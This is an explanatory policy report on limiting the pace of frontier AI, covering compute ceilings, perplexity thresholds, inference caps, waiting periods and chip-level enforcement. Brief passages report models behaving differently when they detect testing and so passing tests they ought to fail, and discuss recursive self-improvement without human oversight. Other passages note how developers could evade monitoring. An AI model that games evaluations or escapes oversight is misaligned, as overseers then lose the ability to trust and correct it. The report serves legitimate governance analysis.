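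Progress is probably less smooth than this reasoning assumes. The factor of 3 is an average, and one good idea could reduce the compute needed by as much as several years of average progress would. The factor may also differ between capabilities. A regulator who relied on it would be using a trend in general performance to predict when, say, help with a biological weapon will require little compute.

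The rate could also rise as AI systems do more of the research. Pachocki thinks that "an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems after a long period of trying. He concedes that deep learning relies more than mathematics on experiments, which take time and chips. He also attributes the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. A sudden jump is still a forecast, but it would be the worst case for a ceiling, because the authority would learn that its limit was too high only after developers had found the new methods.

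### Whether research could continue under a ceiling

Researchers need compute to develop more efficient methods, so a compute ceiling might slow the research that would weaken it. Barnett, who works at MIRI, tested this on past innovations. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3, in DeepSeek-V3 or in their predecessors. For each one, he recorded the total compute the researchers used to train models for the original paper and the combined speed of their chips. He then counted how many fell below various caps.

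Many of these innovations took very little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2017, on a single machine with eight chips. The cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in ten seconds. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of FLOP, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used hardware that ran at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the speed of about 50 H100s.

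A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or a cap of eight H100s on each researcher's or developer's hardware would have excluded only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He concludes the same about US export controls, since rival states probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

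However, half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, because the count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor change in how a model processes its data. If the innovations that took more compute to develop also saved the most compute, a cap would have slowed progress more than the count suggests.

The compute figures also understate what the research used. They leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that confirmed a method at large scale. Barnett could not include innovations that leading companies keep secret, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, he expects his method to overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers under one would economize. They could run their chips for longer, test ideas on smaller models and drop unpromising ideas earlier. Nobody has measured which of these errors is larger.

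Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.1. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will use around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. But the trend comes from a period when leading researchers had plenty of compute, so it reflects how much they chose to use rather than how much they needed.

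### How a regulator could respond

Lowering the ceiling on a schedule would only partly correct for efficiency gains. An authority that expects efficiency to triple each year could divide the limit by 3 every year. Even if that estimate is right, the limit is up to three times too high just before each cut. If efficiency instead improves by a factor of 6 each year, the error doubles every year, and after three years the limit is eight times too high. Companies know their own efficiency gains long before a regulator does and have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

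A falling limit also becomes more burdensome. At first it would restrict only a handful of companies, but eventually it would restrict universities and small firms too, for models that had been legal a few years earlier. The authority would have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller clusters. Lowering the limit on a schedule can delay the danger for years, but not indefinitely.

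MIRI's answer is to restrict the research that lowers X, including its publication. A milder version would leave the research legal but give it less compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what they use their chips for and publish the percentages. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. The company would not have to switch off any chips and could still earn money from them.

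Barnett's results give some reason for doubt. For a company with 100,000 H100s, 20% is still 20,000, far more than most of the innovations in his list required. A smaller share would mean fewer experiments at a time and probably slower progress, but some of the important ideas that need little compute would still be discovered. The company would also have to classify its work honestly, and the line between capabilities and safety research is not always clear.

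Another response is to use compute thresholds for a narrower purpose, such as deciding which developers must disclose information, accept an outside assessment or report harmful events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, discusses thresholds in this role and calls them "often imperfect but necessary tools". It argues that lawmakers should be able to change the numbers and, if necessary, replace the metric. Possible metrics include FLOP and the number of people who use a model.

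Compute then works as a first filter. A developer above the threshold has to test its model, and the result determines what happens next. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces some testing instead of a ban, so the authority can set the threshold low. Better algorithms still make the threshold outdated as fast as they would a ceiling, and a dangerous model below it goes untested. But lowering the threshold should meet less resistance than lowering a ceiling, because it adds paperwork and tests, while a lower ceiling would end projects.

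### Limits defined by capability

A law could also base its limit on what a model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Another principle concerns the pace of the frontier as a whole, and here he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that crosses a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei gives no values for them.

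A limit based on tested capabilities removes much of the difficulty with using compute as a proxy for danger. A model that can carry out a serious cyberattack is over the threshold whether its developer used 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²³. Testing also captures gains from post-training, distillation and longer reasoning, as long as the testers use the model the way a capable attacker would.

Scher and colleagues settled for compute limits because a developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model at least partly exists. Developers can test intermediate versions during training. In a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, testing after every 10²⁴ FLOP gives nine chances to stop before the end. But a capability may still appear between two tests, or only in post-training. By then the developer has weights that someone could steal, and possibly a strong commercial interest in finishing.

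Test results are also less certain than they look. If testers can't get a model to do something, it may lack the capability, or they may not have found the right method. Someone else may find that method a year later, when copies of the model are in wide use. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. The next generation could then pass tests it ought to fail.

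An agency also has to know which models to test. A company that trains in secret won't volunteer its models, but large clusters are visible. Capability thresholds therefore still depend on some knowledge of who has the compute, and it makes sense for an agency to find models by tracking compute and then test their capabilities.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, which would be based on perplexity and other evaluations. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman think the safeguards should focus on monitorability, meaning how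 well people can follow what a model is doing.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −ln(0.1) / 3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A lower number is better. OpenAI reports the loss and calls it log-perplexity.

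On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, although he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the current monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

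A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it still applies at the same loss if a better algorithm gets there with a third of the compute. Developers can also measure loss throughout pretraining, much earlier than they can run most capability tests, and forecast it quite well, so they could stop a run as it approaches the limit.

However, it has the same weakness as a pretraining ceiling, because a developer at the limit could go on improving its model through post-training for a long time. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's and considers loss an excellent research tool,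 but says that a complete system for pacing AI would have to compensate for its drawbacks.

Comparing companies is harder still, partly because their models may use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 190 on a passage, but one tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The first model's average loss per token is 0.76 and the second's is 0.95. A change of tokenizer can also distort one company's record, and thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. Testers can fix this fairly simply by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

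Differences in data are harder to correct for. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which other companies don't have, and a company that trains more on code will predict code better without necessarily having a more capable model overall. A shared test set would help, but companies under a limit would want to score badly on it. A developer could leave some of the relevant material out of pretraining to keep its loss above the permitted minimum, then teach the model the same skills afterwards.

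Loss values are also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest one possible. It can't be zero, since some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum is 0.60 on OpenAI's test set, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that can still be removed. If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only about 17%. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the minimum to bring large gains in intelligence, which would make it difficult to decide how far apart to set a series of limits.

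PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports similar doubts from other companies. Microsoft's AI chief says laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy. A model also improves its perplexity when it correctly predicts a common error in a text. Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date for agreeing on one, and Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

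## Limits on inference and on using a model to build its successor

If a limit covers only training, a developer can still run as many copies of a finished model as its chips can hold. This gap matters more now that developers rely on longer reasoning to improve their models' results. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes that shift as a threat to laws that treat the scale of pretraining as the bottleneck.

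Suppose the developer with 10,000 H100s sets 30,000 agents to work on its own AI research. Each agent is a copy of the newest model that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The model has 100 billion weights, and each agent writes 50 tokens a second. Leaving out the text the agents read, and assuming 10% utilization, the figures are:

- One agent: 10¹³ FLOP/s
- 30,000 agents: 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,000 H100s
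- A year's work: about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In a year, the agents would use almost as much compute as the 10²⁵ FLOP training run, without changing any weights. But they might discover better training methods, which would make the ceiling less effective.

### Why inference is harder to limit

A model that takes 100,000 chips to train may run on a single cluster of a few chips, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), so an authority trying to stop people from running a dangerous model would have to find very small clusters. It would also have to find every copy of the model's weights, which take up only about a terabyte for the top open models. A state that had deleted every copy could probably not prove this to its rivals. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier never to train such a model. The MIRI draft relies on the same reasoning when it allows existing models to run, so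 the draft would work only if governments act before anyone has built a dangerous model.

Most inference is also harmless. The same chips can process a customer's homework question and then run an agent that is designing a new training method. Some inference is part of training, as in reinforcement learning. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that how the growth in inference affects governance depends crucially on whether it serves outside users or feeds training inside the company.

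### A cap on total inference

To enforce a cap on inference, a monitor has to know how many chips are running models, how fast and for how long, but not which models they run or for what purpose. This makes the cap fairly easy to check but very blunt. Aguirre's proposed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would not affect the 30,000 agents, which use 0.3% of it. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop any public service that writes answers for 30,000 people at once.

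The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would set a minimum for harmless uses instead of a maximum for others. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it suggests that frontier companies spend at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The developer with 10,000 H100s would have 500 left for everything else, enough to run about 5,000 agents if it trains nothing. A company with 100,000 H100s would have 5,000 left and could run all 30,000 agents with 2,000 chips to spare. A percentage rule would therefore slow every company but still let the largest do a lot of research.

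A monitor now has to know who receives the model's output. Even a real customer may create a loophole, for instance by using the model to produce training data and selling it back to the company. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and that auditors get extensive internal access to check.

For the safety share, auditors would mainly check that the company publishes its code and results, so they wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used these chips to improve its models would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's real production code, because they would have to reveal it. The Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% and allowing some exceptions.

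If the minimum share for outside customers is set at 100%, the rule becomes a pause, and chips without customers stand idle. Companies could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep making inference more efficient.

### A list of approved models

An authority could instead allow only models that have passed its tests. A monitor would have to know which weights each chip is using. It could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with the fingerprints of approved models, or repeat a sample of requests on an approved copy and see whether the outputs match.

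If the newest model is not yet on the list, all 30,000 agents have to stop or switch to an older model. If it is on the list, they may all continue, because approval does not depend on what they are doing. A list therefore suits a model that is dangerous whoever uses it, such as one that can help build a biological weapon. It is much less useful for a model that is safe for customers to use but could speed up its developer's research.

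The authority also has to decide what counts as the same model. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so under a strict list every small company that adapts a model to its own documents would need a new approval. Better tools and longer reasoning don't change the fingerprint, even when they make the model far more capable.

### A ban on particular purposes

A ban on using models for AI research applies directly to the 30,000 agents in this example, but to enforce it, a monitor has to know what they are working on. The agents write about 130 billion tokens a day, far too many for human inspectors to read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on all prompts, outputs and tool uses. Applying the same method to the public would mean screening everyone's conversations.

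If the company doesn't hide its agents, they are easy to find, but it is hard to decide which tasks the ban covers. One agent might speed up the arithmetic on the company's chips, another might write code to filter data, and a third might test a new training method. Amodei considers the first two mundane and notes that AI companies have used models for such work for years. He puts "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding, at the other extreme. He thinks that this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. A law has to draw a line somewhere between these extremes.

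A company that wanted to hide its research could move it to chips that nobody monitors. Hiding 3,000 H100s would be hard, but running 300 agents would take only about 30 H100s. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore predicts high confidence only if classifiers cover virtually all the relevant clusters. Researchers could also develop a method on secret chips and then use it in a large training run on monitored ones. Inspectors might catch this by reviewing the code and data for that run, but not if the training is secret too.

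Amodei suggested in his first essay on pacing that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier for companies to evade than assessments of how models behave, according to NDTV Profit.

### The waiting period

In November he nevertheless proposed such a limit, a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the delay substantially. The delay would apply only to work on capabilities, so the company could use the new model for safety research from the first day.

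Amodei wants this in law. In the meantime, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

If the developer in the example made the same promise, its 30,000 agents would continue their research with the previous model for two weeks and then switch to the new one. That may slow their work only a little if the previous model is already good at research. METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

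A monitor has to know when training ended and which model each agent uses, and a company can log both. The monitor also has to judge whether the new model improves enough to count and whether a task is really safety research. A developer could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them is significant. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it would drop the exemptions from its own version of the rule if companies exploited them.

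The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the promise almost worthless. If Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations of models, and no progress happens during the waiting periods, the promise delays that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks six generations may be far too many, which would make the delay even shorter. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer period unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

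Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had called the 14 days "non-negligible" a day earlier, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group's model of AI progress gives these median delays:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

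The estimates are very uncertain and assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. For the longer waiting period, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

Lifland's figures for 14 days are lower than Häggström's 84 days, so the two hardly disagree about how much time the promise gains. Lifland compares the promise with having no waiting period and sees some value in practicing the method, while Häggström compares it with stopping, which Anthropic could also do. Lifland would also prefer a pause in AI research, followed by negotiations with China, and he recommends a longer waiting period than Amodei does.

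The AI Futures Project's version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The public could then use a model before its developer used it to build the next one, giving outsiders time to notice problems. The rule would also keep a company's research agents more generations behind when progress is faster. They would be less than one generation behind if the company produced a new generation every year, and more than four behind if it produced one every two months.

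### The hardwired pause

All these limits depend on someone continuing to watch what chips do. Nautilus reports that in early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing to build the restriction into the chips. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarize this "hardwired pause" in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

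Under this proposal, governments would first halt the production of chips that can train frontier models. Manufacturers would make inference-only chips instead, and owners would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. People could still use approved models, but nobody could practically train a new frontier model. Research that needs training would take place in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers would declare their work openly.

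Unlike inference, training needs a backward step, in which the chips calculate how the weights should change and store the new values. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip restricts operations that training needs. This is difficult because the backward step consists largely of the same kind of multiplication as inference. A designer therefore has to restrict something else, such as the chip's ability to change the weights or the order in which it can perform operations.

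The strictest method is to etch the weights into the chip. The Toronto company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as AI Central's *Hardwired* explains. Its HC1 chip holds 8 billion weights permanently in its transistors and can't run any other model. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model, so a rule would have to specify who may change the adapters.

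Such chips currently become obsolete quickly because developers replace their best models so often. A pause would remove much of this commercial problem. Mistakes would also become more expensive, since the owner of an etched chip can't correct a flaw in the weights and may have to replace the chip.

Today's commercial inference chips are often much less restricted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says buyers could probably adapt some, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. It rates the feasibility of true inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years of work. The market has moved towards mixed systems. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes products from Nvidia and from AMD and Cerebras in which ordinary AI chips process the user's prompt and specialized ones write the answer. Under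 a hardwired pause, manufacturers would have to replace the ordinary chips in these systems as well.

The old chips would remain a risk for years. Fithian says governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them and verify that they aren't being used for training. He expects tax and sales records to help, since a business that buys $10 million of computers normally declares them to reduce its taxes. Such records would help less with smuggled chips, which Barnett warns may leave no formal records, or with chips at secret military sites.

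Checking that registered chips do only inference is also unsolved. The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* would want at least one of these before relying on such checks to slow training substantially:

- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
- repeated calculations strict enough to leave almost no room for hidden data in the outputs

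The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Fithian accepts that the tools need more time, but he argues that cheating on a useful scale would be easy to notice. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and a violator would have to pretend that all those chips were doing something else.

According to the plan, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. That dependence is the plan's main weakness. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take only two after ten years. It would still need 1,000 chips only if efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year or less. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. A violator who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need more compute, but at a factor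 of 3 a year, needing even ten times as much would delay them by only about two years.

A pause would probably slow efficiency gains, but the 30,000 agents could keep working. Holliday is right that they couldn't train a successor on inference-only chips, but they could still look for better methods, including ones that researchers can check without training a whole model. Someone with hidden chips could then use the results. The agents might even work faster on inference-only chips. Taalas claims that its HC1 runs a small model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody has published an independent test. A ten-year pause would therefore probably also require banning some AI research and monitoring inference, which the pause is meant to leave unrestricted.

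Halting production is technically the easier part. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible because the supply chain is narrow, and they think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But companies whose models were already approved when the pause began would face no new competitors, and Eichengreen and his coauthors warn that without regulation these companies could become privileged monopolists. The plan also assumes that the United States and China would both want to pause if each could verify that the other was pausing. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be finding the political will.

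## How a ceiling is enforced on chips and in data centers

If the developer with 10,000 H100s may use at most 10²⁵ FLOP, something has to stop the run on day 29. A setting in the company's own software could do this, but an administrator can change it in a minute. A circuit inside each chip could also do it and would be very hard for the company to change. Options between these extremes use cloud providers' records, chip registries, location checks and the cables in the data center. Controls closer to the chip's circuits generally require less trust in the developer but are further from being ready.

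In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or working prototypes exist, and "near-term" that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, while a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature. These are the most relevant to a ceiling:

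| Control | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud records and account limits | Currently deployable |
| Customer identification | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Connection limits | Near-term in data-center wiring, speculative on chips |
| Remote attestation | Near-term with commercial technology, requires R&D against determined attackers |
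| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |

### Quotas in schedulers and cloud accounts

In a large cluster, software called a job scheduler assigns jobs to chips. Administrators can give each project a budget of chip-hours and have the scheduler end the project's jobs when the budget runs out. Performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization.

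That conversion depends on the utilization figure. A cautious regulator who assumed 100% would allow only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the run would end in less than 12 days with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP done. A more realistic budget would rely on a utilization figure that the developer probably supplies.

Companies can use a scheduler quota today to prevent accidents, such as a team starting a larger run than its managers intended. But outsiders have to trust the company completely, since the managers who set the quota can also raise it.

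A cloud provider can impose the same limit from outside the company, because it already records chip types, chip-hours and network use for billing and can suspend an account. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and send warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A warning at 80% of the threshold would come on day 23 of this run.

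Outsiders then have to trust the provider, which may not want to lose a large customer. The limit also doesn't apply to companies that own their data centers, as several of the largest AI developers do.

### Customer identification

A limit on each customer works only if the provider knows who its customers are. Cloud providers could adopt "know your customer" rules like those for banks, and check each customer's identity, real owners, key staff and intended use of the chips. This would prevent a banned company from renting chips under another name, or one company from using several accounts to exceed its limit.

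A single compute provider can enforce a ceiling fairly easily, but a customer can use several providers, and none of them sees the total unless they share information. Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a precedent by requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Yet only two of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer identification by compute providers.

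Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Data center operators may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips they already have. To comply, operators have to find out where their customers are headquartered. The rule does not limit how much compute anyone else may use.

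A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is running. Ansari reports that programs that classify workloads by power, memory and network use have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. However, nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who try to fool them.

Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce mostly false alarms when training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the training jobs and 5% of the others. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flagged job in six would be training. The provider could use these flags to decide which customers to ask for an explanation, but they would be too unreliable for shutting down jobs automatically.

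### Chip registries

A chip registry gives every chip an identifier and records where it goes, from the factory through each owner to its destruction. This would make it harder to move chips into unmonitored clusters unnoticed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one record of what chipmakers produce and sell, and another of who holds the chips afterwards.

Fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide were making advanced chips in 2023, by the count Ansari cites, so starting a registry with new chips is much easier than reconstructing the history of old ones.

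A global chip registry is still a proposal. A registry entry shows only what somebody reported, so the authority has to either trust owners to report sales and moves or check the entries against the actual chips. Owners also have to trust whoever keeps the registry, because it would contain commercially and militarily sensitive information.

### Location checks

A location check can test a chip's registry entry remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. A slow network can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Several servers can narrow down the area.

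Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari relies on, estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking where chips are would cost less than $1 million over several years. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not whether 10,000 chips are in one building or spread over ten, which matters for a limit on cluster size.

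Nvidia already has monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does some of this. The company first announced it as an optional service for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million.

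According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software only reads data, so it can't slow a chip or turn it off. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and hasn't explained how it will check locations during audits. The US government would have to trust the customer to run the software properly and Nvidia to pass on bad news about its own customers. Still, this is a real change since 2025, when Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled location tracking a low readiness rating. Nvidia's version is easier to build than the one they rated because it runs as software on the server.

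### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

The definition is broad enough to include periodic on-site audits, so Commerce could choose a mechanism that changes nothing in the chips, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also objects that the bill doesn't require audits to be random or at short notice, so owners would have time to prepare.

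The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, by Foster's account, they never put this in writing. Nvidia's November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, at least for tracking that doesn't have to resist a determined attacker.

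On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defense bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. It would help the government find smuggled chips, but it would not limit how much computation any chip does or apply to chips that stay in the United States.

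### Limits on connections between chips

An authority can also restrict how fast chips exchange data. In what Al Ramiah and colleagues call a "fixed set" mechanism, chips communicate at full speed within a small group, or pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. This is meant to prevent anyone from combining many pods into one large training cluster. The US government once asked for comments on a version that would keep traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second.

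The limit hinders training because every pod has to share its proposed changes to the model's weights after each step. Suppose the 10,000 H100s are in pods of 50, and each pod holds a full copy of a model with 100 billion weights. In each step, the cluster processes 4 million tokens in about 0.6 seconds, and each pod then has to send its changes at two bytes per weight.

- Data for each pod to send: 200 gigabytes
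- Speed allowed for the whole pod: 50 × 1 = 50 gigabytes per second
- Time for the exchange: at least 4 seconds

Even if the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time, each step now takes nearly seven times as long, so the run takes more than six months instead of 29 days.

The limit hardly affects inference, because each pod has its own copy of the model and can answer requests without communicating with other pods. A pod serving 1,000 users at 50 tokens a second each sends out a few hundred kilobytes of text per second, a tiny fraction of what the limit allows. The limit starts to matter only if the model is too large for one pod. The effect on reinforcement learning would be somewhere in between, since separate pods can make most of the attempts on their own but need the new weights from time to time.

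However, researchers are learning to train with much less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of about 100 with comparable results. The exchange in the example would then take 0.04 seconds, and the limit would no longer slow the run. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. It is still unclear whether these methods work as well for the largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend connection limits only together with controls that track total compute.

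Data centers could impose the limit by installing slower cables between pods. This works with existing equipment but requires trusting the operator not to rewire the building after an inspection. Alternatively, the chipmaker could build the limit into the chip, which would require trusting the chipmaker instead. According to Ansari, no chips with such a limit exist. Ansari also found no study of which speed would block frontier training without harming scientific computing.

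### Meters on the chip

A meter on the chip would count operations directly, so nobody would have to estimate them from chip-hours. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, which would be the cheapest starting point. But Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the count.

Two other designs have been proposed but not built. One, by James Petrie, would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with its own counter and its own control over some essential part. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per circuit is too few once designers add protection against attacks.

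In the other design, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), the manufacturer seals the AI chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors all the chip's instructions and data. One strong case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits. But everything the chip sends or receives passes through the second processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. The second processor could also check compliance with more complicated rules, such as those about which data a developer uses for training.

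In both designs the meter would prevent a developer from under-reporting its compute. Outsiders would have to trust the chipmaker, although an open-source design would let rival companies and governments check it for hidden weaknesses. Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Offline licensing

If a meter only counts, someone still has to act on the result. With offline licensing, the chip enforces the limit itself. This relies on a digital signature. The authority signs with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.

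1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and stores the authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. When the owner wants a licence, the chip produces a random number, which the owner sends to the authority together with the chip's identity.
3. The authority writes a licence for that chip, that random number and a set amount of work, and signs it.
4. The chip checks the signature, its identity and the random number. A licence therefore works only once and on one chip, and changing the allowance would make the signature invalid.
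5. The chip counts down as it works.
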